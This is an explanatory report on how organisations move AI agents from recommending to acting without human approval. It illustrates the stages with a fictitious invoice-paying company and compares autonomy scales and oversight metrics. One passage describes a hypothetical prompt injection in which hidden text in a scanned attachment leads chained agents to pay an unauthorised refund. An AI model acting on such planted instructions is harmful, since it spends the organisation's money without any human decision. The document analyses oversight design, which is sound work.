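# From human approval to automated workflows: the stages of delegating work to AI, and how to tell when one has been passed

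## What changes when people stop approving what AI recommends

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or changing a file. Organisations now hand agents parts of their workflows, the repeated sequences of steps that turn an input into a finished result. Most start by having a person approve what the system proposes, then relax this requirement later. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to lighter supervision once they trusted the systems. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build confidence first and then see how to "incrementally release the human".

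Firms can also move back towards human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of firms that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said they already let some software changes go live after automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. The 19-point fall is probably due in part to who happened to answer, but it is a reason not to assume that firms drop approvals permanently.

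The example throughout is a company that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent reads each one and recommends "pay" or "hold", and a clerk approves or refuses. Each invoice is one case, meaning one run of the workflow from start to finish. The company and all its figures are fictitious.

### Prediction, recommendation, decision and execution

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define prediction as using existing data to fill in missing information. For an invoice, the missing information is whether the company owes the money, and the prediction might be a 97% chance that it does. To turn that prediction into a recommendation to pay or hold the invoice, somebody has to weigh the consequences, which Agrawal and colleagues call judgment. Suppose holding a valid invoice costs the company £50 in staff time and annoyed suppliers. On a £200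 invoice, a 3% chance of paying wrongly is an expected loss of £6, so "pay" is the better recommendation. On a £40,000 invoice, the same 3% chance is an expected loss of £1,200, so "hold" is better.

A decision commits the company to one option. Execution carries out that decision, for example by transferring money out of the bank account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses credit to illustrate the difference. One system may only score an applicant, while another may itself reject the applicant and record the refusal, which raises different legal questions and carries different risks.

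Approving invoices still requires judgment after the clerk is removed. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a decision can be automated only if someone can specify the desired action for every prediction the system might make. The company can replace the clerk's weighing of each invoice with a rule written beforehand, such as "pay if the expected loss is under £50". It can also train the system on people's past choices, or give it a loosely worded instruction and leave it to interpret the rest.

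Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical state revenue department that uses three agents to handle citizens' grievances. One scanned attachment contains text, invisible to a person but legible to the model, that declares the matter settled and orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent faithfully summarises the attachment. The second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, and the third, which has the payment tool, pays it. There is no bug in the system, but no person decided to pay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of what follows, and that it removes an opportunity for review beforehand.

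### Before, during and after the action

Approval comes before the action. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call it a gate because the process produces no outcome without the person's contribution. Intervention during the action works like a switch, because the process runs by default and a person can stop or change it. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role in the two cases differs in kind, although one widely used scale of automation places them at neighbouring levels. For example, when the clerk who oversees invoice payments is off sick, invoices pile up if each payment needs approval, but payments still go out if the clerk's role is only to intervene.

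An intervention has to come while it can still affect the case at hand. If the day's payments go out at six o'clock and a clerk reviews the batch at five, the clerk can stop a bad payment even if the agent chose it hours earlier. An audit of last month's payments is too late to stop any of them, though it may recover some money and can change the rules for next month. A request for permission is also too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes such a request as notification rather than control.

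People can also set controls in advance, such as payment limits or a list of permitted suppliers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for this approach with agents in particular. Stopping an agent at every action defeats the purpose of using one, while reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened.

Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, tend to move from approving each action to interrupting the agent when needed as they gain experience. The default setting requires them to approve each action by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9%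 among experienced ones. Anthropic infers that experienced users monitor the agent actively instead of approving each step. That is plausible, though not every interruption meant the user had caught a mistake. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

The same person may have to approve one kind of action in advance but only be able to stop another. For example, the clerk might still have to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, while ordinary payments go out without approval. Saying "we removed the approval" therefore means little without specifying which action no longer needs it.

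### The four stages

Four stages follow from these distinctions. At the *recommendation stage*, the AI advises, and a person decides and acts. At the *approval stage*, the AI prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves it. At the *exception stage*, the AI acts without prior approval, and people handle the cases it passes to them or step in when they see a problem. At the *automated stage*, people take no part in routine cases and only audit results and set the rules. Published scales of autonomy divide the stages differently, often into more levels.

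The agent makes the prediction and turns it into a proposed action at every stage. Execution passes to it first, and the decision second.

| Stage | Who decides on a routine invoice | Who sends the payment | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Clerk | Clerk | The agent marks each invoice "pay" or "hold". The clerk considers the advice and enters the payment. |
| Approval | Clerk | Agent | The agent fills in the payment and waits. The clerk clicks "approve" and the agent sends it. |
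| Exception | Agent | Agent | The agent pays invoices that match an order. The clerk deals with those it passes on and can stop a payment that looks wrong. |
| Automated | Agent | Agent | The agent pays, holds or returns every routine invoice under written rules. Finance staff audit a sample and revise the rules. |

When a workflow moves from the recommendation stage to the approval stage, the clerk saves some typing. At the exception stage, the agent carries out its routine proposals without waiting for approval, though a person can still stop it. At the automated stage, nobody checks for bad payments before they go out. The same company can have workflows at different stages, such as invoices at the exception stage and hiring at the recommendation stage.

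### Formal and real authority

A person can keep the right to decide and still lose control of what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In its economic model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project, and the superior can always overrule the subordinate. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, and each can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

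If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she is not and he is, she accepts his proposal. On average that is worth *αB* to her, where *α* is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well his preferences serve hers. With *g*(*E*) for the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term is rubber-stamping, which can happen without any negligence on her part. Some projects would be very bad for her, so overruling him blindly might well leave her with something worse than his proposal. He therefore has real authority, and she has only formal authority, with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

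The clerk who approves the invoices is in the superior's position. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses a reviewer's workload as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 10,000 invoices a month takes 500 hours. A clerk with 160 hours can check 3,200 of them, so *E* is 0.32. The agent has a recommendation for every invoice, so *e* is 1. The agent has real authority over the remaining 6,800 invoices, although the clerk's name is on all 10,000 approvals. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the causes of this loss of control, along with urgency, because a pressing deadline leaves the superior little time to investigate.

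Not all of the model carries over to software, because much of it concerns the subordinate's motives, such as the private benefit he gets from a project and the initiative he shows when he expects his superior not to overrule him. The uninformed superior's problem depends far less on those motives. With AI, the question of motive shifts to the human side. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an employer who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice may be closer to what the employer wants, but the employer also has to motivate the person to learn what the options are worth. Where that effort matters, the employer in the paper's model is more likely to leave the decision with the person, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable.

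Who controls what the reviewer sees matters as much as how much time the reviewer has. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. If the clerk's screen shows only a supplier's name, an amount and the word "pay", everything the clerk knows about the case came through the agent. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice.

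People can also lose real authority without choosing to give it up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also argues that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early, but the mechanism fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which *E* falls as the reviewer knows less.

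So the clerk may lose control of the payments long before the company abolishes the approval step. Human control may also remain after that step is gone. A supervisor who approves nothing, but watches carefully and can stop a payment, may have more control than a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything. Baum and Laux argue that such a supervisor can offer stronger protection than a perfunctory approval step. Legal tests of human involvement differ on whether they require approval or this kind of supervision.

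### Why firms remove approvals, and why others want to know

Firms remove approvals because review costs money and delays the work, and the delay grows as agents get faster. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that its researchers, who ran agents at scale, "could not review as fast as the agents produced". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software. A fleet of agents can write more code, but reviewers have no more time to read it. Reading a change properly takes far more effort than clicking "approve", so skimming becomes the rational choice even for people who mean to be careful. Anthropic observed users tuning out repeated prompts and added a mode that lets them approve a whole plan at the start.

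Paul Cheek, whose book is the subject of MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, argues that companies lose competitive ground when they keep people in the loop on decisions that AI can make more efficiently. His argument depends on whether AI can in fact make a given decision more efficiently. A clerk's excessive workload is a reason to doubt the clerk's approvals, but it isn't evidence that the agent pays the right invoices.

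Liability is the most immediate reason outsiders care about the change. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, observes that delegation in organisations redistributes responsibility rather than removing it. Who is responsible when work is delegated to an AI agent is unsettled. Darapaneni and colleagues think a court would probably treat an agent as the instrument of the organisation that configured it and gave it credentials, and would hold that organisation to acts within the agent's permitted scope. But they write that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such, and that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model's provider, the organisation that deployed it and the human reviewer. The reviewer may end up taking the blame unless a record survives of what that person could see.

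The effect on jobs depends largely on who makes the decision. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests replies to emails. An executive assistant typically drafts replies for someone else to send or discard, so the feature does that whole task. A loan clerk who uses it may still choose what to send, and the feature makes the clerk more productive. Counting the firms that have adopted AI does not distinguish these two cases.

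Safety researchers care about human approval because it may be the last check before an irreversible act. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents can take too many different sequences of actions for any test before deployment to cover them all, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen. That person needs information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* rates routine approval without real scrutiny as limited protection. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers commonly train models on human feedback, a careless approval today could reinforce the approved behaviour in later agents.

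## Choosing a scale of stages

Several published scales describe how far people have handed work to a machine, but they measure different things. One measures what the computer does at a single step, another what the user still does, and a third how much of a task the AI completes. The invoice agent can therefore correctly be rated near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

### When silence starts to mean yes

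The oldest of these scales has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew it up for remotely controlled underwater robots. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, compare the original levels with a shorter wording now in circulation. The table applies the shorter wording to one invoice.

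| Level | What the computer does | On an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk works from the invoice alone. |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It lists pay, part-pay, hold, query and return. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows "pay" and "hold". |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It marks the invoice "pay". |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It pays after the clerk clicks "approve". |
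| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It pays at six o'clock unless the clerk objects. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends the clerk a notice. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It pays and answers if the clerk enquires. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It pays and reports only the payments it selects. |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | It pays and the clerk has no part. |

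The invoice agent is at level 4 at the recommendation stage, level 5 at the approval stage, and level 6 or 7 at the exception stage.

At level 5 the agent pays an invoice only if the clerk approves it, whereas at level 6 it pays unless the clerk stops it in time. Suppose the company's 10,000 monthly invoices arrive evenly over 20 working days, or 500 a day, and the clerk has time to check 160 of them. The other 340 wait for the clerk at level 5, but at level 6 the agent pays them all at six o'clock. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong and the clerk picks invoices at random, three or four bad payments go out unchecked on a typical day. No queue forms, and the log doesn't distinguish invoices the clerk read and accepted from those the clerk never opened. A company that treats silence as consent therefore needs to record which invoices the clerk opened as well as which ones the clerk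 stopped.

The length of the veto period matters too. In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the shorter version offers only "a restricted time to veto". Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original table lists human functions such as requesting options and approving an action, but none for stopping one. A company that adopts level 6 therefore has to decide how long the veto period lasts and how a person can stop an action. If the agent sends all 500 notices at two o'clock and pays at six, the clerk has time to check only 80 invoices. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), argues that an important level is missing between 6 and 7, and inserts a level 6.5. An agent could fall between the two levels by announcing a payment a second before sending it, which gives the clerk advance notice but no usable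 veto.

It can still be sensible to treat silence as consent for small sums. Holding a valid invoice costs the company £50, so if 99% of the agent's "pay" recommendations are right, leaving an unread invoice unpaid costs £49.50 on average. Paying it costs an average of 1% of its value, assuming the company never recovers a bad payment. The two costs are equal at £4,950, so the company does better to treat silence as approval below that amount and as refusal above it. It might then run small invoices at level 6 and large ones at level 5.

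### Rating each function separately

The original title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Processing an invoice takes several steps, and the agent may play a different part in each. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

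For an invoice, gathering means reading the document and fetching the matching order and delivery record. Analysing, deciding and acting correspond roughly to prediction, decision and execution. The agent already does nearly all the gathering and analysing at the recommendation stage. The rating for acting rises at the approval stage, and the rating for deciding rises at the exception stage.

The separate ratings show a weakness in the approval stage that a single level hides. If the agent never fetches the delivery record, the clerk may approve payment for goods that did not arrive. Johnson and colleagues raise this as a problem for the idea of higher and lower levels, because whoever gathers the options can also filter them, even though gathering seems like a lesser job than choosing. The company could have the clerk look up the order and delivery record independently for some invoices.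 This would reduce the agent's share of the gathering without changing its authority to decide.

### Rating the person's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine the same agent at all five levels, with the same tools and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

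An *operator* (level 1) plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as search terms or a summary. The agent may propose an action but doesn't carry it out until the operator approves. A *collaborator* (level 2) shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit its output, and can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user, now a *consultant*, for expertise and preferences. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. An *approver* (level 4) hears from the agent only when it can't continue alone, because it needs a password, has hit a failure it can't fix, or needs sign-off for an action. An *observer* (level 5) can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

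The word "approver" can be confusing because the clerk at the approval stage approves every payment, while Feng and colleagues' approver steps in only at certain points. In the worked example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the level 4 agent displays its plan without asking for comments and picks its own datasets. It contacts the user about logins, an access key for one tool, and the format of the final report. An invoice agent that pays most invoices alone and asks for sign-off above £4,950 fits the level 4 description and is at the exception stage.

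Still, the user at level 4 can specify beforehand which actions need approval. If the company lists every payment, the agent is at both level 4 and the approval stage. The agent also waits for approval at level 1, but that level doesn't fit because its user, the operator, plans the work and the invoice clerk does not. An auditor who knows only that the clerk is an "approver" can't tell whether the clerk sees ten invoices a month or ten thousand, but could find out from the list of actions that need approval. The auditor should also ask who the approver is, since the user in Feng and colleagues' scale can be another AI agent.

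Companies may meet these levels in risk reviews. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for ranking the risks of agents that a company builds for itself, adopts all five and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Other scales give similar role names to the AI rather than the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and contributes only when a person calls on it. "We run it with a consultant" could therefore mean that either the software or the clerk is the adviser.

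### Rating the task

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The title refers to O*NET, a US database that breaks occupations into tasks.

| Rating | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | "Adds nothing" | Does the whole task |
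| 1, marginal | Occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | Does the same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Brings "meaningful speed ups or improvements" to parts of the task | "Mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| 3, collaborates | Does "large chunks under close human direction" | "Still makes calls and stitches things together" |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask" | "Supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
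| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Has "little or no" involvement |

*AI-led work* means work at level 4 of this scale, which Anthropic has used to describe how much of its own research AI leads. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks.

Epoch AI wrote the rubric for research tasks, but its wording also fits the invoice agent. At the recommendation stage, the agent is at level 2 or 3, depending on how much the clerk still pieces together. At the approval stage, it does the whole job and the clerk approves the output, which is level 4. The exception stage is harder to rate. If the agent passes 500 invoices a month to the clerk and each takes three minutes, the clerk spends 25 hours on them. One rater may call that "little" involvement and give a 5, while another may consider the clerk a supervisor and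 give a 4. The company can therefore stop requiring approval for routine payments, leaving the agent to decide on thousands of invoices, without the rating changing.

### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, but their proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds the kind of help given at level 4, then level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The test therefore finds the least help the agent needs. An invoice agent that passes without help would be rated level 5 even if its owner required a clerk to approve every payment.

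In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil propose giving each system two ratings. One rates what the system can do, from C1 to C5. A C1 system returns results when called, and a C2 system can reason well enough to advise. A C3 system completes tasks that people define, a C4 system plans and completes open-ended work from a goal, and a C5 system can run a whole operation.

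A second rating, from A1 to A5, covers what the organisation permits the agent to do. At A1 a person does the work and calls the agent for small, bounded jobs. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action must have human approval, be reversible, or have its potential harm limited in some other way. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance and handle exceptions, but don't approve individual actions. At A5 they set only policies. Reviewers rate capability first, which sets the highest permission level available, then step down until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

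ExxonMobil applied this to a platform that collects live sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent sends requests to specialised agents that find gaps in the data, diagnose the cause from logs, and start "backfill" jobs to fill the gaps. Each specialist is at C3. Together they can turn the request "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out, so the system is at C4. But the company runs it at A3, because an unsupervised backfill job can corrupt other systems that depend on the data. A person monitors the results and approves the consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough partly because staff can check the results against known data and reverse the repairs. Staff can only reverse corruption they notice, though, so this safeguard depends on the checking.

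The same system could run at A2, recommending repairs for staff to carry out. The company can move it between A2 and A3 in either direction without reassessing its capability. Another system helps engineers at ExxonMobil interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is capable of A3, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A2 because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and a mistake in sizing equipment is almost impossible to undo once the equipment is down a well.

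The invoice agent follows a set procedure, so C3 is a fair rating, and its highest permission is A3. That covers the approval stage, and also the exception stage if the company can recall payments or limit the damage from bad ones. The automated stage looks more like A4, which a C3 system can't have under the rule. This ceiling is too strict as a general rule. A bank's standing order sends money every month without supervision, and it is far less capable than the invoice agent. Zheng and colleagues allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, so the ceiling makes most sense for open-ended work.

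### Where the scales line up

The following table shows where the invoice workflow falls on each scale. These placements are judgements, because the scales were not written with the four stages in mind.

| Scale | Recommendation | Approval | Exception | Automated | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 4 (2 or 3 if it offers several options) | 5 | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 | No level covers passing on a hard case. Levels 9 and 10 do not guarantee the information an audit needs. |
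| Parasuraman and colleagues | Deciding: medium. Acting: low | Deciding: medium. Acting: high | Both high for routine invoices | Both high | Gathering and analysing are high throughout. The last two stages look alike. |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Approver, if every payment needs sign-off; otherwise closest to operator | Approver | Observer | "Approver" usually means the exception stage. Collaborator and consultant have no clear equivalent. |
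| Epoch AI | 2 or 3 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 | Removing approval may leave the rating at 4. |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A2 | A3 | A3 or A4 | A4 or A5 | A3 includes both approved actions and some unapproved ones. |

On three of the five scales, a single level can cover both workflows where a person approves each action and workflows where a person handles only the exceptions: Feng and colleagues' approver, Epoch AI's level 4, and A3. Sheridan and Verplank's scale separates the two, with one level for acting with consent and another for acting unless a person objects. A firm that reports only "level 4" or "A3" has therefore not said whether a person approves each action.

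### Objections to ladders

Numbered levels can suggest that everyone ought to reach the top. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from assisted agents to "governed autonomy", as part of an "evolutionary path". Each advance depends on demonstrated reliability and can be rolled back, but the path still leads towards more autonomy. Shneiderman (2020) objects to treating computer autonomy as the goal, and proposes rating automation and human control on separate axes so that designers can aim for a high level of both. If the company gives the clerk a button that freezes all payments to a supplier, and an alert whenever a supplier's bank details change, the clerk has more control than before. The agent still pays routine invoices without approval, so it stays at the exception stage. Neither the four stages nor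 any scale in the table would show the clerk's added control.

Shneiderman is right that one axis cannot show both things, but a numbered scale doesn't have to recommend its highest number. Feng and colleagues state that more autonomy does not necessarily make an agent better, and ExxonMobil deliberately runs both of its example systems below the level they can reach. A firm can guard against drifting up the scale by writing down the stage at which it plans to stop and why.

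A single number can also hide differences between steps. The invoice agent is autonomous at matching invoices to orders, semi-autonomous at paying them, and perhaps no help with a supplier who disputes a contract. Johnson and colleagues point out that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The company can therefore pick the agent's level by choosing where the task begins and ends. Higher numbers also don't always mean that the machine does more. Zheng and colleagues' A1 agent carries out small tasks on request, while their A2 agent only gives advice.

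The remedy is to name the step before giving the level, and to rate the most consequential actions separately. This still leaves out what is at stake. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, which includes a pilot at a global bank, add a second rating for the consequences of an error, from 1 for internal and reversible effects to 4 for regulatory, customer or financial harm. With *a* for autonomy (0 to 4) and *c* for consequence, the intensity of testing is

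*E* = (*a* + *c*) / 2, rounded up.

The bank's tool for drafting credit memos has an autonomy of 1 and a consequence of 3, so *E* is 2. An assistant that only drafts therefore still gets more than the minimum testing when the stakes are high. But the formula turns two ratings back into one, so a drafting tool with *a* = 1 and *c* = 4 gets the same score of 3 as an agent with *a* = 4 that handles harmless internal records. It is better to record both ratings. The name of the scale should be recorded too, because Ali and colleagues use the labels C1 to C4 for consequence tiers, while Zheng and colleagues use them for capability.

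Scales based on the user's role can disagree with scales based on the task. The invoice agent at the approval stage rates 4 out of 5 on Epoch AI's rubric because it does nearly all the work, but it may be close to level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale because it cannot pay anything until the clerk agrees. The reverse can also happen. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision. This agent is highly autonomous, but if it only adds up columns for an accountant preparing a tax return, it only assists with the overall task.

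These disagreements are useful as long as nobody converts one scale into the other. A high rating for the task and a low one for autonomy mean that the agent does the work and the person keeps the veto. That may be a good arrangement, or the approvals may have become a formality. The ratings can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure how carefully the clerk reads.

A more radical objection is that levels of automation are of little use to designers. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, questions how well the framework predicts human performance and whether it helps anyone design or operate highly automated systems. Sheridan replies, in effect, that he and Verplank never intended their table as a design guide. That is a good defence of the table, but it does little to justify managers who judge safety by a level number.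 Moving the invoice agent from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the clerk says nothing, but the company has to find out separately how many bad payments will follow.

### Which scale to use

For a single action, such as sending a payment or changing a supplier's bank details, Sheridan and Verplank's levels are the most precise, especially when someone has to establish what happens if the human doesn't respond. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions suit someone redesigning a workflow, who needs to know which part of the work is moving to the agent. Feng and colleagues' roles are useful for comparing products or writing a specification for a supplier, if accompanied by a list of the actions that need approval.

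Epoch AI's rubric is best for rating many different tasks across an organisation and rating them again later. It is poor for detecting when a single workflow has lost its human approval step. A risk committee deciding what to authorise should rate capability and permission separately, so that a better model raises the capability rating without automatically raising the permission rating. Some firms also use trust tiers with numerical thresholds, which are rules for moving between stages and can be used with any of these scales.

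The four stages work best for following one workflow over time. An entry in the company's register might read: "Payments up to £4,950 to existing suppliers are at the exception stage and go out unless the clerk stops them by six o'clock. Larger payments are at the approval stage and are held until someone approves them."

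## Measuring how often people still step in

A register entry records what the company permits, but staff may take part more or less often than the entry implies. The company can measure how often they do by counting human actions in the workflow's log, the time-stamped record of what the agent and the staff did to each case. At least six indicators can be calculated directly from this log, but all of them can rise or fall without any real change in delegation.

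### Six indicators

Suppose the company runs all 10,000 of its March invoices at the exception stage. The agent schedules 9,500 for payment and passes the other 500 to the clerk, each with a proposal. The clerk accepts 450 of the proposals, rejects 50, and stops 40 of the scheduled payments. Nobody acts on the remaining 9,460, so the *no-touch rate*, the share of cases completed without any human action, is 94.6%. Banks and insurers call this the straight-through processing rate.

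| Indicator | In March | What could raise it without a change in delegation |
|---|---|---|
| No-touch rate | 9,460 of 10,000, or 94.6% | Suppliers send simpler invoices, or staff fix problems by phone and the log misses it. |
| Approval rate: share of the agent's proposals that the reviewer accepts | 450 of 500, or 90% | The agent makes better proposals, or the clerk stops reading them. |
| Interruptions: share of the agent's own runs that a person stops | 40 of 9,500, or 0.4% | The agent becomes slower, or the stop button becomes easier to find. |
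| Interventions per case | 540 across 10,000, or 0.054 | The software starts to log one correction as several actions. |
| Escalations: share of cases the agent passes to a person | 500 of 10,000, or 5% | A password expires, or the warehouse files its delivery records late. |
| Time worked without a person | 20 seconds on a typical invoice | The bank's system responds slowly, or invoices get longer. |

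The no-touch rate can rise simply because the clerk has fallen behind. If 300 of the invoices passed to the clerk are still open at the end of March, the company has completed only 9,700, and the 9,460 no-touch invoices make up 97.5% of those. The company can avoid this error by following every invoice that arrived in March until it closes.

The rate would stay the same if the clerk stopped checking the scheduled payments, which is another reason to log the invoices the clerk opens. The rate doesn't depend on whether the agent paid the right amount either, so the company also needs audits to estimate how many untouched invoices were paid correctly.

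A high approval rate is ambiguous because it can result from either an excellent agent or a careless reviewer. Some software adds to the ambiguity by logging an action as "approved" when a setting let it through and nobody looked at it.

Escalations and interruptions are easier to interpret together. If the agent escalates 100 fewer invoices but the clerk has to stop it on 100 more, the clerk intervenes just as often and now has to find the problems unprompted. The reasons for escalations also matter. Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons its coding agent, Claude Code, stops by itself. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were because the agent lacked a password or other access. Fixing the access problems would reduce escalations without giving the agent more authority.

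Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works alone by timing each *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A faster model shortens the turn even if the user delegates the same work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from outside Anthropic, defines a turn as a sequence of activity bounded by human input. If a script restarts an agent that has stopped, there would seem to be two turns under Anthropic's definition but only one under Jellyfish's. Companies that compare their longest turns should first check that they define a turn the same way.

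### Steps, cases and money

An invoice might pass through ten steps, such as reading the document, finding the order and sending the payment. Suppose each step needs a person 10% of the time, independently of the others. Then 90% of steps are automatic, but the chance that an invoice gets through all ten without a person is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other 65% of invoices still involve someone. In general, if each of *n* steps runs without a person with probability *p*, the no-touch rate is

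*pⁿ*.

For 90% of invoices to go through untouched, each of the ten steps would have to run alone about 99% of the time.

In practice, the steps are rarely independent, because a badly scanned invoice tends to cause problems at several of them. The company's 10,000 invoices involve 100,000 steps. If people take part in 10,000 of those steps, the no-touch rate could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how those 10,000 steps are spread across the invoices.

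| Where people take part | Automatic steps | Untouched invoices |
|---|---|---|
| At one step on every invoice | 90% | 0% |
| At any step, independently, 10% of the time | 90% | 35% |
| At all ten steps, but on only 1,000 invoices | 90% | 90% |

A workflow in the approval stage can look like the top row. A software supplier could truthfully call the system "90% automated" while the clerk approves every payment. Removing that approval would raise the share of automatic steps by only ten percentage points, but it would raise the no-touch rate from zero to 100%.

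The share of automatic steps also depends on how finely the software divides the work. If an update logs each of the nine automatic steps as two, 18 of 19 steps are automatic, and the share rises from 90% to 95%. Counting whole invoices avoids this problem.

The agent's share of the work is different again when measured by money. If the 9,460 untouched invoices average £400 and the other 540 average £20,000, the agent handles 94.6% of the invoices alone but only 26% of the money. The share of invoices is more useful for planning the clerk's hours, and the share of money for judging how much a fault in the agent could cost.

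### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's February 2026 study applied several of these indicators to the company's own customers, using two sources of data because each has a gap. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when the user approves or interrupts, but people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software. The public API, through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could analyse only individual *tool calls* there (single actions such as running code or sending a message). Claude classified the data because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

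The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These longest turns reflect the most ambitious uses of the product, so a company whose agent handles short, repetitive cases should not expect similar growth.

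The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix of sessions, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Either change would have lowered the indicator without anyone becoming more cautious about the agent.

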